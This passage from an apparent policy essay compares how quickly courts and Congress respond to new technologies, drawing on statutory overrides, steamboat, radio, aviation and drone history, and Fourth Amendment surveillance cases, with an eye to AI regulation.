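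Requests from the justices seem to matter too. Majority or concurring opinions openly invited an override in about one in five of the overridden decisions, compared with one in fifty of the other decisions sampled. When a dissent strongly urged Congress to act, the median time to an override was 1.5 years, versus 5 years without such a dissent. Justices may write these dissents about issues already in the news, so the difference doesn't prove that dissents persuade Congress.

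Congress was somewhat more likely to override textualist rulings. The Court had relied on a statute's plain meaning in more than two-thirds of the overridden decisions, compared with just under three-fifths of all statutory decisions. The gap was much wider for rulings that relied on comparing one provision with others. More than four in ten overridden decisions relied on comparisons within the same act, compared with one in ten overall, and just under a quarter relied on comparisons with unrelated statutes, compared with 8% overall.

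The overridden decisions relied more heavily on textual arguments, but also on legislative history, purpose and precedent, so the pattern doesn't show that textualism produces rulings Congress dislikes. They seem to have been harder cases, in which the justices used every argument they could find. Byron White, a centrist, wrote the most overridden opinions per year on the Court, and Scalia was well down the list.

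*Duguid* fits this pattern fairly well. The Court read the robocall law narrowly and compared its provisions with one another, which made an override more likely. But the vote was unanimous, and the Solicitor General had supported Facebook's reading. Sotomayor remarked that Duguid's quarrel was with Congress, though she did not ask Congress to change the law.

Christiansen and Eskridge found surprisingly few overrides in telecommunications, and none after the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That act overrode two rulings on telephone regulation, from 1986 and 1994, as part of a complete rewrite of the law. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest that Congress hesitates to change one piece of a complicated system, and that an agency such as the FCC can often fix the problem itself.

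Copyright, where many AI disputes arise, has been more active, though its overrides have tended to reduce owners' rights. The fields with the most overrides are civil rights, tax, bankruptcy, crime and court procedure. Courts do much of the enforcement in these fields, and the losing parties often have lawyers and lobbyists who know which congressional committee to approach.

Money alone doesn't secure an override. Business groups testified more than anyone else outside the executive branch, but they often failed to stop overrides they opposed. They may be better at keeping Congress from taking up rulings that favor them, which a count of overrides would not show. Prisoners and criminal defendants almost never won in Congress.

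This evidence concerns only Supreme Court decisions. Nourse warns that the override rate would probably drop dramatically if the count included every federal court, because Congress rarely hears about lower-court decisions. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and *Steidinger* are both lower-court decisions.

### Overrides since 2011

Congress continued to override Supreme Court rulings after the Ledbetter Act of 2009, although Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* reported in July 2026 that the act was the last law to respond directly to one. In May 2009, four months after the act, Congress overrode a confusing 2008 ruling on money laundering. In June it gave the Food and Drug Administration the power over tobacco that the Court had denied the agency in 2000. Christiansen and Eskridge also count an override in the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010.

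Their count stops in 2011, but at least three later statutes meet their definition:

- **Restitution for victims of child sexual abuse images.** In 2014 the Court held that a man who possessed such images owed the victim only an amount that reflected his own part in her losses. A 2018 statute kept that test for people who trade in the images but set a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant. It took a little over four and a half years.
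- **Pregnant workers.** In 2015 the Court gave pregnant employees a complicated test for claiming lighter duties. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, generally requires employers to make reasonable adjustments. It took almost eight years.
- **Arbitration of harassment claims.** Since 1991 the Court had allowed companies to send discrimination claims to arbitration. A statute of March 2022 lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court anyway, whatever they signed beforehand. It took 31 years.

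Roll Call is more accurate if "directly" means a public rebuke of one ruling soon after the Court made it. None of the three came quickly, and all had support from both parties.

Support from both parties isn't always enough for Congress to override a ruling. In several cases starting in 2010, the Supreme Court narrowed what people can patent, including some kinds of software. Roll Call reports that groups of Republicans and Democrats have repeatedly introduced bills to change those rules and that every attempt has stalled. The rulings still apply to inventors of AI software.

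### Precedents that survive an override

After Congress passes an override, judges still have to notice it. Widiss (2020), in *Communication Breakdown*, describes a study in which she and Brian Broughman traced how often courts cited three groups of Supreme Court decisions: those the Court itself had overruled, those Congress had overridden, and those that remained undisturbed. They counted citations from five years before the change to ten years after it, excluding those in which the court noted that the precedent was no longer good law.

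Citations to a decision dropped quickly after the Supreme Court overruled it, but after Congress overrode one, they declined about as slowly as citations to decisions that had been neither overruled nor overridden. Ten years after an override, courts still widely cited most of the overridden precedents as controlling.

Some of those citations are legitimate, since an override may replace only part of a ruling, and new statutes usually don't apply to earlier events. To account for this, Broughman and Widiss compared overrides and overrulings that changed the earlier ruling to the same extent, and they left out the first two years after each change. The difference remained. Citation counts can't show whether a particular judge was wrong, so Widiss also read cases decided under the ADA Amendments Act of 2008, in which Congress rejected the Court's narrow definition of disability. Several years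 later, some judges were still applying the old definition. Some didn't mention the Act at all, and other judges copied their mistakes.

The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis usually add a warning to a precedent only after a court has said that a statute replaced it. On average, the warning took more than four years to appear, and only about a fifth of the overridden Supreme Court decisions ever got Westlaw's strongest warning. Decisions overridden by a rebuke often got a warning within a few months, while those overridden by an update often waited several years. Updates, the kind of override most likely to be needed for AI, are slow to pass and then slow to reach the judges who should apply them.

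Even a judge who knows about an override may have trouble deciding how far it goes. In 1991 Congress changed the test for proving the cause of discrimination under the main civil rights statute. A House committee expected courts to apply the new test to similar laws, but Congress didn't add it to those laws. The Supreme Court later treated the omission as deliberate and gave the age discrimination law a different test. A textualist court can thus read an override in one statute as evidence that Congress didn't want the same change in another.

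### A faster procedure for canceling agency rules

Congress can act much faster when its procedures allow it. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a new agency rule with a resolution that both houses pass and the president signs. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority. Congress must use this procedure within a limited time after the agency issues the rule. The agency can't bring back substantially the same rule unless a new statute allows it.

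Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel 22 agency rules in 2025, compared with 20 in all previous years. One was a December 2024 tax rule that would have required some cryptocurrency trading services to report their customers' sales. President Trump signed the resolution canceling it less than four months later. Congress overrode court decisions 28 times in the 2000s.

The comparison somewhat favors Congress, because in 2025 one party controlled both houses and the presidency, and most of the rules it canceled came from the previous administration. Canceling a rule is also easier than replacing one, since nobody has to agree on new wording. The cable companies and the copyright owners needed more than eight years to agree on theirs.

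Christiansen and Eskridge would like a similar fast track for overrides. If six justices asked Congress to look at a statute and committees in both houses approved a bill, both houses would have to vote on it without a filibuster. This might help pass updates that both parties accept but nobody finds time for. It would do little to help override Duguid, since no justice asked Congress to step in and the latest Senate bill went to committee without a Republican sponsor.

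## How long first statutes took for earlier technologies

Congress can override a ruling only after a court has made one. With a new technology, people more often ask how long it took to pass the first law. The table gives the date of the first law for each of eight technologies, along with the events people might count from. The dates are for the United States, and some of the "firsts" are arguable.

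| Technology | First commercial use | First serious harm | Early court rulings | First national statute | First major revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1816, boiler explosion | 1811–12, on a monopoly | 1838 | 1852 |
| Motor cars | 1896 | 1899, pedestrian killed | Early 1900s, on accidents | 1966, on safety | 1974 |
| Radio | 1920, broadcasting | 1912, interference during the *Titanic* rescue | 1923, on licenses | 1910, for ships; 1912, for all senders | 1927 |
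| Aviation | 1914, passenger service | 1908, passenger killed | 1923, on trespass | 1926 | 1938 |
| Genetic engineering | 1982, insulin | 1999, death in a gene therapy trial | 1980, on patents | No general statute | None |
| Commercial internet | About 1990 | 1988, Morris worm | 1991, on hacking and defamation | 1996 | 1998 |
| Civilian drones | 2013, first approved flights | 2017, collision with an Army helicopter | 2017, on registration | 2012 | 2018 |
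| Driverless cars | 2018 | 2018, pedestrian killed | First claims settled | None by the end of 2025 | None |

Courts ruled before Congress legislated in five of the eight cases. But the early rulings on steamboats, aviation and genetic engineering decided questions unrelated to danger: who could run steamboats in New York, whether a plane trespasses on the land below it, and whether an inventor can patent a living bacterium.

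The date of the first national statute also makes American legislatures look slower than they were, because states may act first. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, Connecticut limited the speed of cars in 1901, and Nevada passed a driverless car law in 2011, seven years before the first paid rides. These state laws were initial responses, while the national statute is usually closer to a settled rule.

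### Counting from different days

The lag for steamboats depends heavily on the starting date. Robert Fulton began commercial service on the Hudson in 1807. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly boiler explosion came on June 9, 1816, near Marietta, Ohio. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York Harbor, and the House of Representatives took up the problem for the first time. On April 25, 1838, the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The first federal steamboat safety act became law on July 7, about 31 years after Fulton began service and 22 years after the first deadly explosion.

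| Counting from | To the 1838 act | To the 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial service, 1807 | 31 years | 45 years |
| First deadly explosion, 1816 | 22 years | 36 years |
| First debate in Congress, 1824 | 14 years | 28 years |
| The *Moselle*, April 1838 | 10 weeks | 14 years |

Congress took 31 years to pass the act counting from 1807, or ten weeks counting from the *Moselle*. The count from 1807 measures how long passengers traveled without a federal safety rule, and the count from 1816 measures how long Congress left a known danger unregulated. The count from the *Moselle* measures only how fast Congress could finish a bill that the Senate had already passed in January.

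The lag also depends on whether it is measured to the first statute or to the first one that worked. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) made steamboat owners have their boilers inspected every six months, but it set no standard for the inspection, and the owner paid the inspector $5 each time. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) found no sign that the act reduced explosions, but they found a sharp drop after 1852, when Congress set up a federal inspection service and required yearly pressure tests. Measured to 1852, the lag from the first deadly explosion was 36 years.

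The first statute can even come before the technology. New York's legislature granted a monopoly on steamboats in 1798, nine years before Fulton's boat ran, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Livingston v. Van Ingen, 1812*. The legislature wanted to encourage the invention, and legislatures often pass laws to encourage an invention well before they try to make it safe.

The lag for aviation also depends on where the count starts. A commenter on *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes posted on the forum LessWrong, counts 23 years from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The lag is 12 years from the first scheduled passenger service. *How do new technologies diffuse*, which covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years, so a count that starts with the invention can include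 many years when there was little for a law to regulate.

### What made Congress act

Disasters are the best-known trigger for first statutes. Kaal's *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity* lists the need for a crisis among the reasons regulation is slow, and suggests that governments watch where investors put their money instead of waiting for one.

Engineering research also contributed to the first law. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for engineers and craftsmen, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories. They reported in 1836 and 1837, but Congress still passed no law. By the time the *Moselle* exploded, the engineers had explained the problem and the Senate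 had passed a bill, so only the House had to change its mind. Congress strengthened the law only after seven explosions killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

A radio distress call saved 1,200 lives when the liner *Republic* sank in 1909. In June 1910 Congress passed the first American radio law, which required large passenger ships to carry a radio and a skilled operator, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Congress Passes First American Radio Law*. The law didn't allocate frequencies, so stations kept interfering with each other, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wireless Ship Act of 1910*. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says interference contributed to delays in rescuing the *Titanic*'s passengers in April 1912. Four months after the ship sank, Congress required every radio operator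 to have a federal license.

Sometimes an industry asks for a law. In the 1920s airlines needed the public to trust flying, and Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, lobbied for a federal aviation bureau from 1922. Congress passed the *Air Commerce Act* in 1926, giving the Secretary a duty to "foster air commerce" and the power to inspect planes and test pilots. The lawyer William MacCracken helped draft the act and then became the first official in charge of enforcing it, according to *Aviation, 1903-1948* (DRE, 2022), an essay on a legal history blog. The big airlines also wanted protection from competitors, and in 1938 a new statute automatically gave eighteen of them permanent rights to their existing routes.

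In January 2011 a Google lobbyist approached Nevada legislators about a bill that would tell the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing driverless cars. The bill passed that year. California passed its own law in 2012, after Google had spent about $140,000 on lobbying there. Nevada's law passed quickly partly because it left the details to the department and barely addressed the hard question of who pays after a crash.

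An agency that already has power over the field can act faster than a legislature. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, drawing attention to high-speed computer trading. On June 10, the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that halted trading in major stocks whose prices moved 10% in five minutes.

Existing agencies can also make a new statute unnecessary. In 1986 the White House divided the regulation of genetic engineering among the agencies that already regulated drugs, food, pesticides and plants, so Congress never had to write a general law. But agencies can also delay legislation to protect their own powers. In the 1930s the Post Office, the Commerce Department and the Interstate Commerce Commission each controlled part of aviation policy. The heads of the first two delayed the 1938 reform by fighting every attempt to take their powers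 away.

Court rulings have also prompted legislation, most clearly in radio. The 1912 law, which Congress wrote for radio telegraphs rather than broadcasting, required a license from the Secretary of Commerce. In 1923 a federal appeals court held that the Secretary had to license anyone who met the statute's requirements, and in 1926 another federal court held that he couldn't add conditions of his own. Stations could then ignore their assigned frequencies and hours, which caused chaos on the air, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*.

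In November 1926, in the *Oak Leaves* case, an Illinois judge gave a Chicago station a right to its frequency because the station had been using it, much as settlers could gain a right to land by farming it. Three months later, Congress passed the Radio Act, which put a commission in charge of licenses. Hazlett (1998), in *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, argues that Congress did this partly to stop courts from creating such property rights, because licensing suited both the broadcasters and the regulators.

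This is good evidence that strict readings push legislatures to act. The 1926 ruling applied an old statute as written, and Congress replaced it within a year. But conditions were unusually favorable, because those hurt by the ruling included a cabinet secretary and an organized industry. The people hurt by *Duguid* are far less organized.

Circumstances also helped Congress act quickly on drones. The 2012 statute barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making new rules for model aircraft, so in May 2017 the D.C. Circuit struck down the agency's requirement that hobbyists register their drones. Congress restored the requirement that December. Seven months is very fast for an override, especially of an appeals court ruling, but the FAA wanted the rule back and Congress could add it to the annual defense bill.

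### What courts did in the meantime

Courts did the most to adapt the law for cars. In the early twentieth century, American judges treated a car much like a horse or a streetcar, and held that it wasn't a public nuisance just because it might frighten horses. *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, by Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov, describes how judges then adapted the rules for railroad crossings. Drivers at first had the same duty as horsemen, to look and listen for trains. As accidents increased, courts also required drivers to stop.

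In 1927 the Supreme Court went further and said that a driver who couldn't see the tracks might have to get out and look. The Court backed away from this in 1934, partly because a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to the car. It corrected itself in under seven years, which is quick by its standards.

Courts also decided who could sue. In 1916 New York's highest court let an injured driver sue Buick even though he had bought the car from a dealer. But courts couldn't set speed limits or standardize traffic signals through lawsuits, and ordinary negligence rules often worked badly for car accidents. State legislatures took over much of this work. In 1966 Congress gave a federal agency the power to set safety standards for all new cars, which no court could have done.

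Courts took 23 years from their first answer to settle the main question about landowners' rights against aircraft overhead. Under the old rule, landowners owned the air above their land, so every flight was a potential trespass. In 1923 a Minnesota trial judge refused to apply that rule to planes, reasoning that it came from an age when nobody could use the upper air, but his ruling bound only the parties. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, yet landowners near Cleveland were still suing over a neighboring airport and flying school in *Swetland v. Curtiss Airports Corporation* (1930), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the main question in *United States v. Causby* (1946). It held that a landowner is entitled to compensation for government flights only if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with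 the use of the land.

Judges applied existing copyright and defamation law to radio. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that a hotel "performed" music when it piped broadcasts into guests' rooms, though in 1968 it held that cable television systems did not perform the programs they carried. In 1934 a federal judge held a Kansas City station liable for a defamatory remark in a network program, even though the station could not have anticipated or prevented the remark.

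Victims of steamboat explosions got very little from the courts. To help them, the 1838 act treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise, but Langlois and colleagues report that few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them. The Supreme Court's main contribution was its 1824 ruling, which struck down New York's steamboat monopoly and confirmed that Congress could regulate boats traveling between states. According to Invention & Technology, the ruling led to a boom in steamboat building, and so to more explosions.

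### Why these cases are not a fair sample

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) mentions some recent choices of older technologies to study for lessons about AI. Verity Harding used the space race, in vitro fertilization and the internet, and Waqar Zaidi used aviation and atomic energy. Governments argued about all of these for years, and few people write legal histories of technologies that caused little dispute.

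A table like the one above leaves out technologies that never got their own statute. Some were inventions that existing law handled quietly, so leaving them out hides many of the courts' successes. Others were harmful products that no legislature ever regulated, and leaving them out makes legislatures look quicker than they are. Nobody knows how large either group is, so we can't correct for them.

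A small sample can also support opposite lessons. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites aviation, where safety improved more than a thousandfold, and says that no field with major effects on the public has flourished without regulation. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) credits the growth of biotechnology and the internet to early rules that were narrow and light.

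Langlois and colleagues compared steamboat explosions with how far people traveled. Their yearly figures average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 9 in 1847–51 and 2 in 1853–60. Most of the improvement therefore came before any effective federal law, as builders made better boilers and pumps. The 1852 act still helped. They estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 instead of 2.2. Their paper is a first draft based on 36 years of data, but it suggests that the length of a legal delay doesn't show how much harm the delay caused.

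Few studies measure lag across many technologies. *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) records when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and when they required drivers to wear seat belts. A country that acted early on one of these didn't reliably act early on the others, and richer countries often didn't act earlier. A country therefore doesn't seem to have a typical speed that we could apply to AI. The study doesn't compare courts with legislatures.

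*Accountability in AI* (2021) estimates that AI went from widespread discussion of principles to proposed EU regulation about twice as fast as data protection did. That suggests lawmakers may be getting quicker, but the estimate compares only two cases, and the AI regulation was still a proposal.

In these eight cases, Congress often waited decades to act, but it could pass a law within weeks or months once it had a bill ready and a strong reason to pass it. Its first statute usually needed major repair. Where the table shows a revision, it came 6 to 15 years later, except for the internet, where Congress tried again after two years because the Supreme Court had struck down the main part of its 1996 law.

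These intervals may not carry over to AI. The steamboat engine had reached its lasting form by the late 1830s, so the 1852 law dealt with much the same machine that had been exploding for years. If Congress took 14 years to fix an AI law, the systems it was written for would be long out of use. Steamboats also gave plenty of warning, because explosions were frequent and each one was small compared with the country. If the first great harm from AI is very large, or builds up unnoticed, there may be no smaller disaster like the *Moselle* explosion to prompt a law in time.

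*Regulatory lags for new technology* concludes that AI could advance to a decisive point over half a decade or more without meaningful political control. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence is a few rough estimates of regulatory lag, including one of about two decades for computer hacking. Nevada's driverless car law and the 2012 drone statute show that legislatures can act before anyone is seriously hurt. But industry wanted both laws to help put its machines into use, so they are weaker evidence that a legislature would act in advance to restrict a technology whose makers don't want it regulated.

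### A direct comparison: 3D printing

Kołacz and colleagues compare courts and legislatures directly and argue that the better choice depends on what people know about the danger. With some technologies, such as driverless cars, people know what kind of harm to expect but not how often it will happen. Courts handle these well at first, because each lawsuit brings them facts without their having to look for them. As the courts' rules multiply and begin to overlap, a statute can put them in order.

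Other technologies could cause harms that nobody can foresee. Research can't settle how much of this uncertainty to accept, because that depends on what people will tolerate. One view is that legislatures should decide, since their job is to combine the preferences of many people, while judges are reluctant to take sides on ideological questions.

They treat 3D printing as an example of the second kind and focus on homemade guns. After the activist Cody Wilson published plans for a plastic gun that anyone with a printer could make, Philadelphia banned unlicensed people from printing guns, and members of Congress proposed new laws. The State Department told Wilson to take the plans down, and he went to court. The courts had to consider free speech and the right to bear arms, which the authors think distracted them from whether people should be allowed to print guns at all. They conclude that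 for 3D printing, "Statute is superior."

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of one city ordinance, bills in Congress, an agency's order and a few rulings, and the paper calls its examples "neither conclusive nor exhaustive." It identifies no statute that Congress passed in response to printed guns. The State Department responded quickly, but it was using powers it already had, so its speed is little evidence of how fast legislatures act. The constitutional questions that slowed the courts would also slow any statute. The paper gives almost no dates, so it can't show whether courts or legislatures were faster. It mainly argues about which institution is better suited to decide.

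The theory is more useful than the evidence, but it depends heavily on how to interpret a legislature's inaction. Kołacz and colleagues want the legislature to decide which kind of technology it is dealing with, and they treat inaction as a decision to leave the matter to the courts. The record on overrides suggests that Congress often fails to act because it is busy or divided. If so, a technology with unforeseeable dangers could be left to the courts by default, even though Kołacz and colleagues think courts are the wrong place for it.

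## Electronic surveillance: a century of courts and Congress taking turns

The history of police surveillance includes the dates missing from the 3D printing comparison. Since 1928, American courts and Congress have both made rules for wiretaps, phone records and e-mail, often in response to each other.

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures." If a police technique counts as a search, officers usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if they show probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. If it doesn't count as a search, the Constitution doesn't limit it, and only a statute can. Judges enforce the Amendment mainly by keeping illegally obtained evidence out of trial.

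### Wiretaps, 1928 to 1968

Roy Olmstead smuggled whiskey from Canada to Seattle during Prohibition and did much of his business by telephone. Federal agents tapped his lines from public streets. In 1928 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the wiretapping was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because nobody had entered his home or office. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the wires were no more part of his home or office than the highways they ran beside. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Amendment had to cover subtler invasions of privacy than the break-ins its framers knew.

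*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) describes this as the first reported criminal case in which federal agents used a wiretap. The Court therefore ruled soon after the practice began, though the telephone was fifty years old.

Taft noted that Congress could exclude such evidence by statute. In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress forbade people to "intercept any communication and divulge" its contents without the sender's permission, but it didn't say how to enforce the ban. In 1937 the Supreme Court enforced it by excluding the evidence from federal trials. The Justice Department then decided that agents could listen as long as nobody used the recordings in court, and the FBI went on wiretapping. Solove (2005), in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*, quotes a later attorney general who called the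 provision, which lasted 34 years, the "worst of all possible solutions."

The Court abandoned *Olmstead* in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Federal agents had put a microphone on a public phone booth where Charles Katz regularly placed illegal bets. The Court held that someone who shuts the door and pays for a call is entitled to assume that nobody else is listening. It later adopted a test from Justice John Harlan's separate opinion, under which the police conduct a search when they invade an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable.

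Also in 1967, the Court held in *Berger v. New York* that a wiretap order must describe the conversations sought and have an end date. Congress used both rulings as a guide when it passed the Wiretap Act in 1968. The act requires officers to show that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work, or are too dangerous, and it limits each order to 30 days. Congress took only a year, partly because the Court had already told it what the Constitution required.

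### Records that other people keep

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that bank customers have no constitutional protection for their bank records, because they have revealed the information to the bank. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied it to the phone numbers a person dials. Baltimore police suspected Smith of making threatening calls to a robbery victim, so they had the phone company install a pen register, a device that records dialed numbers.

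Congress responded to both rulings. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally requires the government to get a subpoena for bank records and to tell the customer, though it can often delay the notice. The Pen Register Act of 1986 requires a court order, but the judge must grant it whenever the government certifies that the numbers are relevant to an investigation. After a 1978 ruling let police search a student newspaper's office for photographs, Congress passed a 1980 statute that generally makes police use a subpoena instead, which a newspaper can challenge.

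These protections are weaker than a warrant requirement. Solove points out that most of the statutes don't exclude evidence obtained in violation of them, so defendants have little reason to complain about violations. Congress also left some rulings in place. In 1986 the Court allowed the government to take highly magnified aerial photographs without a warrant, and by 2005 Congress had passed no statute in response.

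### How the 1986 Act aged

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which included the pen register rules, also protected e-mail before any federal appeals court had ruled on it. Police needed a warrant for messages stored for 180 days or less, but only a subpoena or a court order for older ones.

The 180-day rule was reasonable for the e-mail of 1986. Storage was expensive and people downloaded messages to their own computers, so a message left on a provider's server for six months looked abandoned. After Hotmail appeared in 1996 and Gmail in 2004, people began keeping years of correspondence on company servers, and the rule gave the least protection to the messages they had chosen to keep. The Act was also unclear about messages that a user had opened but left on the server. A Justice Department manual treated them as ordinary stored files that investigators could get with a subpoena.

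A court corrected the rule first. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's e-mails from his provider without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states from Michigan to Tennessee, held that e-mail deserves the same protection as letters and phone calls. It ruled the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government read e-mail without a warrant. The court still admitted Warshak's messages because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith. Large e-mail providers then began to demand warrants nationwide. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for all stored e-mail, but the bill died in the Senate.

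The 180-day limit was a proxy for abandonment, much as a compute threshold is a proxy for danger. Once storage became cheap, an e-mail's age was no longer a good sign of abandonment, though the statute's wording was still clear. Detail alone wasn't the problem, since the Wiretap Act is just as detailed but has aged better because listening in on a phone call hasn't changed much. Even the imperfect 180-day rule gave e-mail users some protection 24 years before *Warshak*.

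### Phones that record where people go

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search but disagreed about why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device. Justice Alito, joined by three other justices, objected that the Court was judging a 21st-century technique by "18th-century tort law" and would have relied on the long-term monitoring (Alito, 2012). He thought legislatures were better placed to follow changing public attitudes to privacy, the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2012) reports.

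Two years later, in *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court required a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest. Alito agreed with the result but again asked legislatures to act. He called the Fourth Amendment a "blunt instrument" and offered to reconsider if they drew reasonable distinctions between kinds of data. Congress passed no such law before the Court decided its next phone case.

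In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. They did so with a court order under the 1986 Act, which required less than probable cause. The third-party doctrine seemed to allow this, since the phone company already had the records. But the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a person keeps a reasonable expectation of privacy in such a record of their movements. The government now needs a warrant in most circumstances (Harrington, 2018, *Supreme Court Takes Fourth Amendment Case about Cell Phone Location Data*).

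The newest ruling concerns geofence warrants, which order a company to identify the phones that were in a certain place at a certain time. In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police got a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 meters during the hour around the robbery. After two rounds of narrowing, Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie.

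The trial judge thought the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. An appeals panel held that there had been no search, and the full Fourth Circuit split evenly on that question. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on June 29, the Supreme Court held that there had been a search, even though the police obtained data for only a short period. Google's records were also more revealing than Carpenter's, averaging 720 location points a day instead of 101. The vote was six to three, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do," The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Alito dissented.

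The ruling came seven years after the robbery. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court. Google had announced in December 2023 that it would store this history on users' phones, so the Court was ruling on a database that the company had already decided to give up.

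### Who answered first

The table counts from roughly when each technology or kind of record became available. The court rulings are all from the Supreme Court except the one on e-mail, *Warshak*.

| Technology | Counted from | Court ruling | Federal statute | First to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone wiretaps | 1876 | 1928 (52 years) | 1934 (58 years) | Congress |
| Numbers dialed | 1960 | 1979 (19 years) | 1986 (26 years) | Congress |
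| Bank records | 1970 | 1976 (6 years) | 1978 (8 years) | Congress |
| Stored e-mail | 1980 | 2010 (30 years) | 1986 (6 years) | Congress |
| Phone company location records | 1983 | 2018 (35 years) | 1986 (3 years) | Congress |
| GPS tracking | 1995 | 2012 (17 years) | None before the ruling | Supreme Court |
| Smartphones | 2007 | 2014 (7 years) | None before the ruling | Supreme Court |
| Google's location history | 2009 | 2026 (17 years) | None written for it | Supreme Court |

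The courts took 23 years on average and Congress took 20, but Congress's average covers only the five technologies it dealt with. For those five, the courts averaged 28 years. These averages depend heavily on debatable starting dates. Federal agents began tapping phones in the 1920s, so counting from then would cut both wiretap figures by more than 40 years. Congress also gets credit for answering the phone location question in three years, though it wrote its 1986 rule for customer records and the rule happened to cover location.

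The order of events is more reliable than the averages. Courts gave the first answer in six of the eight cases. Their lead would be larger if the table included lower courts, such as the appeals court that in 2007 allowed police to search an arrested man's cell phone without a warrant, seven years before *Riley* forbade it. But in the first three cases, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution gave no protection, and Congress provided the first federal protection. Since 2012, the Court has provided it instead.

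### Kerr and Solove

Law professor Orin Kerr started a long argument over this history with *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004), which challenged the popular view that courts should lead the response when technology threatens privacy. He wanted judges to be cautious while a technology is changing and legislatures to write the main rules.

Like Bennett Moses, he worried that a judge sees one dispute, which may not be typical. He added that judges often rely on questionable metaphors to understand a new technology and can't tell whether the metaphors are accurate, in a passage he reposted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*. He argued that legislatures can consult experts and update their rules often. He thought Fourth Amendment rules lagged behind statutes by at least a decade.

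The 2001 ruling in *Kyllo v. United States* illustrates Kerr's concern. The Court required police to get a warrant before pointing a thermal camera at a home, at least while such technology was "not in general public use." Within ten years, anyone could buy a heat-sensing thermometer for about $50, and Kerr was no longer sure that police needed a warrant.

Daniel Solove replied that Congress was slower than the courts. It had made major changes to surveillance law only in 1934, 1968, 1978, 1986 and 2001, and those to domestic surveillance law came 34, 18 and 15 years apart. Congress usually acts only after an uproar, while a court has to rule whenever a case raises the issue. Solove also doubted that statutes were clearer than court rulings, since Kerr himself had called surveillance law "famously complex, if not entirely impenetrable."

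Solove is right that courts ruled first on wiretaps, bank records and pen registers. But Kerr has a good answer, because a quick ruling that people have no protection doesn't help them. Kerr is also right about e-mail, though the 180-day rule makes his claim that legislatures keep their rules up to date look much weaker.

Solove prefers the arrangement of 1967 and 1968, in which the Court set out principles and Congress worked out the details, though he doesn't claim that courts are better lawmakers. Under his approach, judges would accept a statute's procedures, even without an ordinary warrant, if the statute limited how much the police collected, focused collection on particular suspects and provided real oversight.

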